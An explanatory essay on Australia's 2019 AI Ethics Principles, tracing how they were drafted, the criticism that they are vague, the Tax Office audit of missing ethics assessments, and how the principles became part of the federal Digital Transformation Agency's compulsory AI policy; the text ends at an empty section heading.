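# Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the government's policy on its own use of AI

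## What the eight principles say and where they came from

Australia's AI Ethics Principles are eight short statements about how organisations should design, build and use artificial intelligence. The federal industry department published them on 7 November 2019 as voluntary principles for businesses and governments. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital policy for the federal government, now requires federal agencies to assess certain uses of AI against them. Under the rules that the DTA (2026) set out in January, agencies must finish the assessment before they deploy the system. According to the Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*, the requirement applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which in practice means departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government rather than separate corporations.

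The first draft of the principles came from Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, CSIRO (the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation), rather than from the industry department. The department was called the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science in 2019 and is now the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

### From the April draft to the November text

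The government funded an AI ethics framework in its 2018–19 budget, and the industry department paid Data61 for a discussion paper. That paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), is built around case studies. In one, a school district in Houston used proprietary software to rate its teachers and fired some of them. The teachers' union challenged the software in court, complaining mainly that its workings were hidden, and the district settled and stopped using it. Dawson and colleagues tied the case to fairness, transparency, contestability (the ability to challenge a decision) and accountability, four of their eight "core principles for AI".

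The paper also proposed nine tools for putting the principles into practice. The first was impact assessments, which were meant to be standard and auditable, so the idea behind today's compulsory form was already there in 2019. The paper did not propose making any of this compulsory. People consulted for it had warned that heavy regulation would drive innovation offshore, and it offered the principles as "a guide only", on which lawmakers might later build more specific codes or laws.

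Consultation ran from 5 April to 31 May 2019. The department asked the public seven questions, including whether these were the right principles and whether the tools would let an organisation apply them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), a study of the responses, reports that the department received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial* reports that respondents largely favoured a principles-based approach but wanted more on security and practical guidance on how to apply the principles.

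The November list again had eight items, which hides how much had changed.

| April 2019 draft | November 2019 text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Generates net benefits | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | The comparison of benefits with costs disappeared; society and the environment came in |
| Do no harm | No heading of its own | Deception now falls under human-centred values, safety risks under reliability and safety |
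| Regulatory and legal compliance | No heading of its own | A reference to anti-discrimination law survives under fairness |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | Security joined the heading |
| Fairness | Fairness | Inclusion and access came in; the instruction to keep training data free from bias went out |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | A duty to inform people became, in part, a chance for them to find out |
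| Contestability | Contestability | "Algorithm" became "AI system"; communities, groups and the environment joined the individual |
| Accountability | Accountability | Human oversight came in |
| No equivalent | Human-centred values | New: human rights, diversity and autonomy |
| No equivalent | Reliability and safety | New: operation in line with the intended purpose |

Several of these changes match what submitters had asked for. The Australian Academy of Science's *Comments on “Artificial Intelligence”*, written jointly with a project at the Australian National University, argued that the first two draft principles contradicted each other, because a net benefit presupposes some acceptable level of harm and "do no harm" rules it out. It also called the principle of obeying the law redundant. The department dropped all three headings. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019), in *Gradient Institute’s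 submission to the public consultation*, pointed out that a system could satisfy every draft principle and still leave people no choice about whether to deal with it, and the final text names autonomy. Microsoft asked for "AI system" in place of "algorithm", and the department largely made that change. These matches do not prove that the submissions influenced the department, since others among the 130 may have made the same points. The department also turned down some requests. For example, the Academy wanted transparency, explainability and contestability folded into accountability, arguing that they matter only so far as they serve it, but the department kept them separate.

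Submissions influenced the framework, and Pileggi (2026), in *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks*, also traces it to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report by the engineering association IEEE.

The November version also replaced "must", which appeared in seven of the eight April principles, with "should", which appears in all eight. The April draft had no legal force either, so the change took away no rights, but "should" fits a voluntary text better.

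### The principles one by one

The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) gives each principle a one-sentence statement and a few paragraphs of explanation. The definition of an AI system is broad. Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics 'trial'* quoted it at the launch as a collection of technologies that solve problems and perform tasks "without explicit guidance from a human being". Most of the principles have "AI systems" as their grammatical subject, so readers often have to work out which person or organisation is supposed to act.

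The first principle, human, societal and environmental wellbeing, is that AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment, ideally including future generations. Whoever sets a system's objectives should identify and justify them, and should account for good and bad effects inside and outside the organisation, even if the system only makes internal work more efficient. The April draft included a crude test that benefits had to exceed costs. The final text has no test, and gives no rule for a system that helps many people and hurts a few.

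Under the human-centred values principle, AI systems should respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy. The department lists four threats to autonomy: deception, unfair manipulation, unjustified surveillance, and a mismatch between what a system is said to do and what it does. This is one of the few places where it is clear who should act, since organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate AI should ideally hire staff from diverse backgrounds. The principle also permits interference with "certain human rights" where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". Courts use similar tests, but a judge decides after hearing both sides. The principle does not specify which rights may give way or who decides whether the interference is justified. Because the text is voluntary, that decision will usually fall to the organisation responsible for the interference.

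Under the fairness principle, everyone who deals with a system should be able to use the related product or service, organisations should consult the people it may affect, and the system should not discriminate unfairly against individuals, communities or groups. The examples in its explanation are age, disability, race, sex, intersex status, gender identity and sexual orientation. The principle leaves the meaning of "unfair" open, except that systems should comply with anti-discrimination law. Caetano and Simpson-Young showed that this leaves a developer with a lot of work, because a computer cannot follow the instruction "be fair". Someone has to turn it into a formula, such as setting prices to maximise profit, provided that the profit margins on men and on women differ by no more than 10%.

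Under the privacy and security principle, organisations should have data governance for all the data a system uses or generates, and should protect against security weaknesses, deliberate attacks and foreseeable abuse. The link between the data and the inferences a system draws from it should also be "sound", and organisations should keep checking that it is, which goes further than data protection usually does. An agency could store personal records securely and still fall short by drawing conclusions about people that the records do not support.

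Under the reliability and safety principle, a system should do what its makers meant it to do, accurately and reproducibly "as appropriate", and organisations should test and monitor it to make sure it continues to. It should pose no "unreasonable" safety risks, and safeguards should be in proportion to the risk. This is probably the easiest of the eight principles to test because an organisation can check performance against a stated purpose fairly directly, although the organisation also writes that purpose.

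The transparency and explainability principle has seven audiences, including users, creators, accident investigators, regulators and the public, and each needs different information. People should be able to understand when AI is significantly affecting them. They should also be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system, whatever its impact, and learn the key factors behind an outcome. The wording has softened slightly since the launch, when the aim was to ensure that people "know" when a system significantly affects them. By August 2021, when the Commonwealth Bank reprinted the principles, the aim was that people "can understand" when this happens.

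As far as Lyons and colleagues could establish, no earlier framework of this kind had made contestability a principle in its own right. Under this principle, there should be a timely way to challenge the use or outcomes of any AI system that significantly affects a person, group, community or the environment. People should have enough access to the information behind a result to challenge it effectively, and oversight of decisions that significantly affect rights should include human judgment.

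How widely this principle applies depends on the word "significant". The April paper printed the principle twice, once for an algorithm that "impacts a person" and once for an algorithm that "significantly impacts" one, and the department chose the narrower version. Many submitters then asked what the word meant. The Consumer Policy Research Centre asked whether the consumer, the service or someone else would decide what was significant. The final text leaves the threshold to "the context, impact and application" of the system, which is nearly circular because the size of the impact is what has to be judged. The same undefined word limits part of the transparency principle and the provision for external review under accountability, so an organisation that reads it narrowly reduces its commitments under all three principles.

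Accountability, the last of the eight principles, is the most explicit about people. Those responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it. The only "must" in the explanation is that the accountable organisation and individual must consider what level of human control suits the system. Where a system has a significant impact on someone's rights, independent oversight bodies, which the text does not name, should be able to review it and get complete information. One version of the April draft made people answerable "even if the impacts are unintended", but the final text omits those words.

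### The business trial and the meaning of "voluntary"

When the principles were launched, Karen Andrews, the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, announced in *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* that National Australia Bank (NAB), Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and the software company Flamingo AI would trial them on real work.

Commonwealth Bank applied the principles to Bill Sense, an app feature that helps customers plan regular payments up to a year ahead, according to Business Chief's *CBA is testing the federal government's AI ethics principles*. NAB applied them to a service that checks a customer's identity by matching a face to a document. iTnews' *NAB pilots facial recognition for identity verification* reports that the bank sent any request the system could not verify to a human banker instead of rejecting it. The principles were meant to prompt design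 choices like this, although NAB might have made this one anyway.

CommBank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021) summarises the lessons, which were mostly about what buyers and developers of AI can each control. Companies that bought AI concluded that they remained accountable for it but depended on the vendor for information about its training data and limitations. Developers found it hard to manage a system's ethical effects after they had sold it and no longer controlled its use. Participants also found fairness harder to judge and measure than some other principles. This is useful but fairly weak evidence that the principles work. The companies had volunteered, and a bill planner and an identity check that NAB's case study rated "fairly low-risk" are far less consequential than decisions about welfare or prison sentences.

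Companies outside the trial had no obligation to do even this much. The principles came with no regulator, penalty or duty to report, so a company could adopt all, some or none of them without explaining its choice. InnovationAus reported on launch day that the government described the principles as "aspirational", and the same article carried the first complaints that they were vague. Even companies that adopt the principles don't need to analyse every use of AI fully against all eight, as the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis explains in *Australia's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework*, giving the example of accounting software that contains AI.

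The minister's release described the principles as complementing existing legal obligations, which bind an organisation whether or not it has adopted the principles. Privacy, copyright and consumer protection law all apply to AI, as Information Age reported in an article on later CSIRO guidance, and so does anti-discrimination law. If an employer's screening software rejects applicants because of their sex, the employer risks breaking discrimination law, even though the fairness principle is optional. If the software treats the sexes alike but the employer gives rejected applicants no way to challenge the result, the employer departs from the contestability principle but faces no legal consequence for doing so unless another law gives the applicants a right of review.

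## The criticism that the principles are too vague, and the national framework's answer

Critics usually call the principles vague, but they mean three different things: the wording doesn't tell a developer or an official what to do, the principles conflict and aren't ranked, and nothing happens to an organisation that ignores them. These complaints need different remedies, because longer guidance can clarify the wording but may not settle which principle should take priority, and it does not make anyone comply.

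On launch day, Paul Shetler, a former head of the Digital Transformation Office, the DTA's forerunner, told InnovationAus that many of the words in the principles were "completely undefined" and that the principles were a PR move that would have no impact on businesses. He argued that the government had to be specific about what it wanted, because no company will admit that its work is bad for society. This is a fair criticism of the wellbeing principle, which almost any company can claim to meet. It fits contestability less well, since a company either has a way for people to challenge a result or it doesn't.

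### How developers read the wording

The best evidence that the wording is too vague comes from CSIRO, whose digital arm wrote the first draft of the principles. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April that year. Three of the paper's ten authors had also worked on the 2019 discussion paper, so they had no obvious reason to be hard on the principles.

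The interviewers gave each participant a summary of the eight principles and asked which three or four were most relevant to their work. They then asked how each had come up, what the participant had done about it and what tools would have helped. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in 10, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in 3. Participants were choosing the principles most relevant to their work, and several worked on genomes, drones or threatened species rather than on decisions about individuals, so the low numbers don't show that they ignored those principles.

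Participants understood fairness in different ways. One took it to mean training a model on diverse data. Another mentioned removing identifying information and said that those who bear a system's burdens should also get its benefits. Another pointed out that medical researchers have to exclude some groups of patients to get a clear signal, while a system for assessing loans has to treat everyone the same way. On contestability, one participant described clinicians overruling a system's risk score. That is a useful safeguard, but it does not help patients who want to object, and the principle is about people in their position.

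Participants disagreed about accountability too. One held that a technology's creators are as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another said that developers had no control over whether a system still worked in ten years and "shouldn't really care about it". Under the principle, responsible people should be identifiable, but this doesn't settle which participant is right.

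Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the principles seemed to address users and people affected by AI more than developers. They suggested adding "design notes" beneath each principle, with practical steps such as recording everything needed to reproduce a system's output. They also suggested separating transparency from explainability, because participants tended to treat the two as one and talk only about explaining outputs. Several participants said the principles give no guidance on where organisations should not use AI at all, a gap that design notes would not fill.

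The participants all came from one research organisation and had volunteered or been suggested by colleagues, so the study can't show how common these differences are in a tax office or a bank. But they were capable people, and they took different instructions from the same short summary. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), by the same CSIRO group, gives a reason for caution about the remedy, which is that principles of this kind lack empirically proven methods for putting them into practice.

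### Conflicts between the principles

The complaint about ranking goes back to Access Now's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's Paper Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the digital rights group sent that May, when the principles were still in draft. Access Now argued that putting net benefit first made the framework utilitarian, so that a large enough benefit to society would always outweigh harm to an individual. It asked whether a company's profits could justify eroding the public's privacy, and whether harm to welfare recipients was acceptable if it saved other people money. Under human rights law, by contrast, some harms are never permissible, and trade-offs between conflicting rights are exceptions, handled through established standards and institutions.

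Access Now therefore wanted a minimum standard beneath the eight principles more than a ranking of them. It proposed a new first principle, that no benefit could justify violating human rights, and it wanted legal compliance to come before any discussion of ethics. It cited guidelines from a European Commission expert group as a model because the group had derived its four principles from fundamental rights, although those principles are also unranked.

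The November text met only part of this request because it included human rights as one of eight considerations rather than as a minimum standard. The department also cut the wording on unintended impacts that Access Now had specifically praised.

Developers also face conflicts in their everyday work. One CSIRO participant had sometimes chosen a model that was easier to explain over one that was slightly better. Others said that protecting privacy could make a model less useful, or that a medical system might work properly only if its developers used data from a single ethnic group. Sanderson and colleagues argued that designers and developers should not have to weigh such choices alone.

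A follow-up paper, *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023), catalogued ten interactions between the aims behind principles like these and identified a conflict within fairness itself. Suppose that 90% of applicants belong to a large group and 10% to a small one. Model A is right 95% of the time for the large group and 80% for the small one, while Model B is right 88% of the time for both. Model A is right more often overall (93.5% versus 88%), so it is fairer if fairness is about individuals, but Model B is fairer if fairness is about groups. A developer can't settle which model to deploy by reading the fairness principle more carefully.

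Some conflicts involve three principles at once. Differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to make it hard to extract any one person's data from a model, usually reduces overall accuracy a little but can reduce it much more for under-represented groups. A developer who protects privacy this way may make the system both less reliable and less fair. Principles can also support each other. For example, greater transparency can reveal that a system is unfair and create pressure to fix it.

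*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of dealing with these conflicts. The crudest is to pick one aim and prioritise it over the others. Developers can also accept a loss on one aim to reduce a specific risk, then add safeguards to limit the damage. Or they can chart how each design choice affects each aim before they build anything.

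Another method is to score each option on each aim, give the aims weights that add up to one, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose a bank can identify callers by voice alone, which scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for privacy, or by voice and face together, which scores 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, voice alone wins by 0.85 to 0.70. If the bank gives accuracy nine-tenths of the weight, voice and face together win by 0.86 to 0.81. The bank's choice of weights decides the result, even though the numbers look objective.

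The remaining method comes from medical ethics. Anyone who overrides a principle must have a stronger justification for the one they prefer, have no morally better alternative, and infringe the overridden principle as little as possible, among other conditions. Two developers can apply these conditions conscientiously and still reach different decisions. Sanderson and colleagues did not propose a fixed ranking of the principles. They recommended that organisations look for conflicts early, weigh the aims for each system and record their reasons, though these records are only useful if someone checks that they exist and reads them. A general text probably can't require more than this, because the right balance between privacy and accuracy for a bank's phone line may be wrong for a cancer clinic.

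### An ethics rule that nobody monitored

At the Australian Taxation Office, the record often did not exist. The Auditor-General presented the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* to Parliament on 24 February 2025. The Tax Office already had much of what critics of the national principles were asking for: six data ethics principles of its own, assessment forms, guidelines with examples of good behaviour, training, and a review panel for hard cases. From January 2022, its staff had to complete a data ethics assessment for every new or significantly changed data activity, including AI.

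As of August 2024, 32 of the 43 AI models the Tax Office was using (74%) had no completed assessment. That figure somewhat overstates the breach, because the rule did not cover older models that had changed little. The Tax Office interpreted the rule as covering 24 models, 22 of them new and two significantly changed, and 14 of the 24 (58%) had no completed assessment. The Australian National Audit Office found this interpretation inconsistent with the Tax Office's own guidance, which counted updates to a model or its data as significant changes.

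The Tax Office did better with its newest models, but four of the 14 it deployed between July 2023 and May 2024 lacked the required assessment. It also could not show that it had assessed bias and fairness while developing any of the 14.

One group of the Tax Office's models helps identify incorrect claims for work-related expenses. The data ethics team asked the models' data scientists for an update in December 2023 and again in February 2024 but got no response, although both teams sat in the same part of the organisation. The Tax Office finished the data ethics assessment in December 2024, more than three years after it began using the first of these models.

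The Tax Office looked at two possible biases in one of the models. It decided that men's over-representation in audits was not an inherent bias, because men claim larger deductions. It also examined whether the model was more likely to select people who prepare their own tax returns than people who use an agent, but never explicitly concluded whether that was a problem. If the Tax Office had agreed on a definition of fairness beforehand, it would have been harder to leave that question unanswered.

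The audit is strong evidence that detailed guidance is not enough. The Tax Office's data ethics team kept a register of assessments but did not monitor whether staff completed them as required. The Tax Office agreed to complete the missing assessments and introduce monitoring. However, the audit did not directly test the eight national principles, and the Tax Office's own six principles left out parts of them, such as reproducibility. None of the 43 models made fully automated decisions, which limits the harm a missing assessment could do.

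Other agencies may have had even less in place. Of the 56 federal bodies that reported using AI by June 2024, only 15 had internal policies on assurance, the checks and records an agency uses to show that a system works as intended and that its risks are managed. A parliamentary committee warned in *Report 510: Proceed with caution* that AI would soon outpace the government's ability to set up effective governance unless the government acted immediately.

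### The case for general wording

Defenders of the principles reasonably reply that one text has to cover chatbots, tax models and systems nobody has built yet, so the detail belongs in lower-level documents. The National AI Working Group's *Initial National Framework for AI Assurance*, an early draft by federal, state and territory officials, took this view. It proposed the principles as a "flexible base" that could develop with the technology, and encouraged each government to adapt them and issue its own guidance. The CSIRO interviews partly support this argument, since a definition of fairness that suited loan applications would have been wrong for medical research.

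The defence works only if someone writes the detail, and it doesn't address enforcement. The national framework is a good test of the defence because Australia's governments used it to jointly write the next level of detail.

### What the national framework added

Federal, state and territory ministers agreed to the framework on 21 June 2024, a year after deciding to work towards a consistent approach. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), a working group chaired by the Commonwealth and New South Wales used that state's 2022 AI assurance framework as its baseline. The governments also drew on earlier DTA guidance, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's research into public trust, and the industry department's work on regulating AI. They used two more sources from people who had pointed out gaps in the principles. One was a CSIRO catalogue of responsible AI practices,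 and the other was guidance on implementing the principles by CSIRO and the Gradient Institute, whose submission had criticised the 2019 draft.

The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) has two parts. One consists of five "cornerstones", which are arrangements that a government should consider whatever the system:

- **Governance:** policy or business areas should lead the use of AI, with technologists in support, and agency leaders should be able to see which uses they answer for.
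- **Data governance:** data should be authenticated, reliable, accurate and representative, and staff should know their legal duties in handling it.
- **A risk-based approach:** agencies should assess each use separately, review it when the system enters a new phase of its life, and keep the paperwork light where the risk is low.
- **Standards:** where practical, governments should follow AI standards, such as the international standard for AI management systems.
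- **Procurement:** contracts may need to cover the ethics principles, accountability, access to information and proof of testing. Agencies should also consider whether a vendor could support a review after an incident.

The procurement advice addresses the dependence on vendors that companies had reported after the 2019 business trial.

The other part consists of 27 practices, each attached to one of the principles.

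| Principle | Practices | An example of a specific step |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Document intentions, consult stakeholders, assess impact | Consider alternatives that do not use AI |
| Human-centred values | Comply with rights protections, include diverse perspectives, ensure digital inclusion | Involve people who have experienced marginalisation |
| Fairness | Define fairness in context, comply with anti-discrimination obligations, ensure good data and design | Train staff to spot and report biased outputs |
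| Privacy protection and security | Comply with privacy obligations, minimise personal information, secure systems and data | Consider whether privacy-enhancing technology would give similar results |
| Reliability and safety | Use suitable data, run pilots, test, monitor, prepare to disengage | Plan for switching the system off quickly |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose AI use, keep records, explain clearly, support frontline staff | Keep a register of AI uses and their limitations |
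| Contestability | Understand legal obligations, communicate rights and protections | Provide timely human review |
| Accountability | Assign roles, train staff, build a positive risk culture, avoid overreliance | Flag and address incorrect outputs |

In 2019 the fairness principle was that AI systems should be inclusive and accessible and should not discriminate unfairly. The 2024 practices made it more definite in three ways. First, governments had to work out what fairness meant for each use, considering the expected benefits, the likely effects and the vulnerability of the groups involved. Second, the practices committed governments to complying with anti-discrimination law and added religion to the list of protected attributes. Third, they restored a concern for data quality, after the department had cut the draft's instruction about bias in training data, and included audits of inputs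 and outputs as one way to address it.

The national framework requires a government to define fairness but lets it choose any definition. The fairness practices do not set a measure or an acceptable gap between groups, and they do not require the government to publish its definition. An agency choosing between Model A and Model B would now know that it had to decide what counts as fair, but it could still defend either choice. This is largely consistent with the case for general wording, because the right definition depends on the use, but it also means that the framework only passes the hardest decision down to the agency.

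Under the 2019 contestability principle, people should have a timely process for challenging an AI system that significantly affects them. The 2024 practices are more specific. Governments should tell people about their rights and how to challenge a system's use or outcomes, create an avenue for objections and redress, and ensure timely human review throughout the system's use. Governments also commit to following the law on administrative decisions, including access to reviews and investigations. A person who challenges a government decision may therefore have legal rights, unlike the rejected job applicant, who has only an employer's voluntary promise.

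But the governments did not specify how many days count as "timely", whether the human reviewer must be independent or able to overturn the result, or what "significantly" means. The practice on communicating rights covers people affected by "each AI use case", which seems broader than the principle above it, and the governments did not explain the difference. Contestability has only two practices, fewer than any other principle.

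The framework addresses conflicts only in places. If a system is hard to explain, a government should weigh its benefits against that limitation, record its reasons for going ahead and apply closer oversight. This is close to what the CSIRO group recommended. The framework also brings back the net-benefit test that Access Now attacked, asking governments to assess whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, but adds a commitment to comply with legal protections for human rights. That is closer to the minimum standard Access Now wanted, although the lack of a national human rights charter, which the group pointed out in 2019, leaves gaps in those protections.

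The framework changed very little on enforcement. Governments commit that they "will" comply with existing obligations on human rights, discrimination, privacy and administrative decisions. Most of the other practices are ones they "should" follow, and not every use of AI needs all of them. iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework* contrasted this with New South Wales, which in 2022 had made internal assessments compulsory for public sector AI projects and required external reviews above set risk thresholds. Western Australia had introduced its own AI risk assessments in March 2024. The national framework only required other governments to consider oversight bodies for high-risk uses.

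The ministers left each government to set its own requirements in line with its laws and circumstances. For federal agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency committed to developing and piloting an assurance framework.

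## How the principles entered the Digital Transformation Agency's policy

The DTA's policy on the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 1 September 2024, ten weeks after ministers agreed to the national framework. The eight principles gave that framework its structure, but they were not the foundation of the DTA's policy. In version 1.1, the first to take effect, the DTA named them only in Attachment A, a list of related frameworks, and did not require agencies to follow them. The Queensland Government, by contrast, told its own agencies that month that they "must align" to the principles.

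### What version 1.1 required instead

Under version 1.1, each federal agency's two main duties were to designate an accountable official, responsible for carrying out the policy, and to publish a transparency statement by February 2025 describing how it uses and governs AI. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) calls accountability and transparency the anchor of the government's strategy for regulating its own AI.

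Each duty covers part of one principle. An agency could comply with version 1.1 by naming one official for all its systems, whereas the accountability principle calls for identifiable people at each phase of a system's life. The transparency principle would entitle taxpayers to find out why a model had selected their returns for audit, but a transparency statement describes an agency's AI only in general. Statements also had to describe how the agency monitors its systems and protects the public from negative impacts, which relates to reliability and safety. An agency could meet all these requirements without deciding what fairness means or giving anyone a way to challenge a result.

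The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) also wrote separate principles for the policy itself. Version 2.0 has ten, divided among the DTA's *Strategy and oversight*, *Preparedness and operations* and *AI use case impact assessment*. Clear accountability, transparency, protection from harm and ongoing monitoring have counterparts among the eight AI Ethics Principles. The ten omit fairness, privacy and contestability, unless "lawful" and "ethical" use implies them. They also include two aims with no counterpart among the eight, which are adopting AI to improve efficiency and building AI capability for the long term.

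This is partly because the eight principles describe what an AI system should be like, while the Digital Transformation Agency's ten describe how an agency should adopt AI. The DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) presents the policy as a way to enable "accelerated and sustainable adoption", which was never the purpose of the eight principles.

### Who and what version 2.0 covers

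Version 2.0 replaced the earlier policy on 15 December 2025. The DTA again included the principles in a list of related frameworks, *Appendix A*, alongside model contract clauses and advice on public chatbots, but this time it also mentioned them in the policy's duties.

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), the policy is compulsory for all non-corporate Commonwealth entities and optional for corporate ones. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, including the domestic security agency ASIO, are exempt but may adopt parts of it. The Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Federal Police are exempt only in their intelligence roles. These exemptions exclude from the policy some of the uses of AI that the principles most obviously concern, such as surveillance by intelligence agencies.

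The policy regulates AI use cases, meaning specific applications of an AI system to achieve an objective or perform a task. One product can have several use cases. An agency that introduces Microsoft Copilot can treat it as a single use case and apply the duties for its riskiest application, or it can assess applications separately, such as meeting summaries and letters about benefits.

A use case is in scope if it meets any one of the criteria in Appendix C, where the Digital Transformation Agency lists five:

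- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause "more than insignificant harm" to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of them.
- The public might interact directly with the AI, or feel a significant impact from it, without human review.
- The AI's design involves personal or sensitive data, or security classified information.
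- The DTA has declared the use case an elevated risk.

This is a lower threshold than the "significant" impact that triggers the contestability principle, because the risk of any harm that is more than insignificant brings a use case under the policy. The personal data criterion doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of harm, so it is the easiest to apply and may well cover the most systems.

Incidental uses such as grammar checks are out of scope. So is early experimentation, as long as it doesn't commit the agency to a design, risk harming anyone or create privacy or security risks. Agencies should look carefully at uses in areas such as recruitment, law enforcement, health and education, although these are not automatically high-risk. Each agency decides whether a use case is in scope and must document that decision during the design phase.

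### The duties and their deadlines

Some duties apply to the whole agency and others to each in-scope use case. Only some of them involve the eight principles.

| Duty under version 2.0 | Deadline | Connection to the eight principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable official and transparency statement | Continued from version 1.1 | None stated |
| Strategic position on adopting AI | 15 June 2026 | None stated |
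| Approach to responsible AI, including incident processes | 15 December 2026 | Agencies must inform staff who design and implement use cases about the principles |
| Training for all staff | 15 December 2026 | None stated |
| Register of in-scope use cases, with an owner for each | 15 December 2026 | Owners must be familiar with the principles |
| Screening new use cases and assessing those in scope | Agencies must begin by 15 December 2026 | The DTA built the assessment tool on the principles |
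| Screening existing use cases and applying the relevant duties | 30 April 2027 | The same tool applies |

The incident duty covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, human rights violations and environmental damage, as well as technical faults. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) adapted its definition of an AI incident from a draft by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under the DTA's guidance on operations, agencies need a clear process for dealing with incidents, and a senior executive or governance body must oversee the remedy. Staff and the public must also have ways to report safety concerns. These reporting channels partly provide for contestability, but the policy doesn't give a person who reports a concern the right to have a human reconsider a decision.

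Each in-scope use case needs an accountable use case owner, who is responsible for its assessment and monitoring. This requirement brings the policy closer to the 2019 accountability principle than version 1.1 was, because someone is now accountable for each use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* allows agencies to split the role, for example between a business area and a technology area.

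For each use case, the register must include the owner's name, the criteria that brought it into scope, its risk ratings and the date its assessment was last updated. Agencies must send the register to the DTA every six months. A register like this might have exposed the Tax Office's missing assessments much earlier, but it only covers uses that an agency has registered, and DTA staff would have to read it to notice any gaps.

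After deployment, agencies must monitor each in-scope use case and update its assessment when there is a "material change" in the use case's scope, usage or operation. The policy's list of definitions includes AI, use case and incident, but not material change. The Tax Office and its auditors had already disagreed about a similar threshold.

### How strongly the principles bind agencies

The duty to inform staff is the weakest of the three connections in the table. An agency needs "a way to inform" the people who design and implement its use cases, and a link on an intranet page might be enough. The duty on owners is a little stronger because it falls on a named person, but the DTA set no test of familiarity, and owners can delegate their tasks to other suitable staff.

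The assessment has more force because agencies must finish it and apply the agreed risk treatments before they deploy an in-scope use case. They can use the DTA's impact assessment tool or their own process, but their own process must include everything in the tool and must not produce a lower risk rating than the tool would.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) did not mention the eight principles in the assessment rule. It required agencies to use the tool or an equivalent, and it built the tool on the principles. If the DTA reorganised the tool around a different list, agencies would have to follow the new version, because their internal processes must keep up with the tool's updates. It is therefore fair to call the principles the foundation of the tool, but too strong to call them the foundation of the policy, since most of the policy's duties, from the register to the transparency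 statement, would work just as well without the principles.

### Extra duties for high-risk uses

The assessment rates both the inherent risk, before the agency adds new controls, and the residual risk, which remains afterwards. If the inherent risk is medium, the agency should consider putting a board or senior executive in charge of the use case. If it is high, the agency must put one in charge and must give the accountable official its reasons for the rating, the proposed mitigations and the residual risks.

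An agency that decides to deploy a high-risk use case must also notify the DTA and review the use case at least every 12 months. The notice does not give the DTA a veto. The DTA says notification is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an AI Review Committee, a second group of officials, to advise agencies before they deploy new use cases whose residual risk is high. The committee can also advise on uses that an agency considers especially sensitive, complex or novel, and on serious incidents after the agency has finished responding to them. Its advice is non-binding.

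The committee's remit depends heavily on agencies' own judgements. An agency might rate a fraud-detection system as high-risk but conclude that its controls reduce the residual risk to medium. It must still tell the DTA, but the case reaches the committee only if the agency also calls it sensitive, complex or novel. An agency that overestimates its controls could therefore miss the committee's advice on a system that is still high-risk.

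iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* (2025) reported that the members would come from within the public service. The six members do all hold government posts. The DTA's chief executive chairs the committee, and the Tax Office's chief data officer and the Privacy Commissioner are among the others. They know how agencies work, but nobody on the committee represents the people whom government decisions affect.

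### Why the principles became compulsory as business moved on

While the DTA was building the principles into a compulsory process, the industry department was replacing them for business. On 21 October 2025 it published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, a set of six practices that it described as evolving both the eight principles and the ten guardrails of an earlier voluntary safety standard. On its page about the principles, last updated by the department on 2 December 2025, the Australian Government now says in the past tense that they "guided businesses and governments". On the same day, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced version 2.0 of the policy and a tool for assessing use cases "against Australia's AI Ethics Principles".

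The most likely explanation is that the two bodies were writing for different readers and had different amounts of earlier work to preserve. The department described its new guidance as being for industry. Inside government, ministers had organised the national framework around the eight principles, and the DTA had piloted its assessment on them in 2024. Switching to six practices would have meant reworking both the framework and the assessment. Neither change required the other, but the odd result was that the principles gained force in government just after the department that published them had moved to the six practices in its own guidance.

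APS AI Tracker, a website that records changes to agencies' transparency statements and uses AI models to summarise them, reproduces the August 2026 version of the department's own statement in *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. In it, the department described its approach as aligned with the six-practice guidance and with the DTA's policy. That policy still requires the department to assess its in-scope uses against the eight principles.

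### Enforcement and the record on transparency statements

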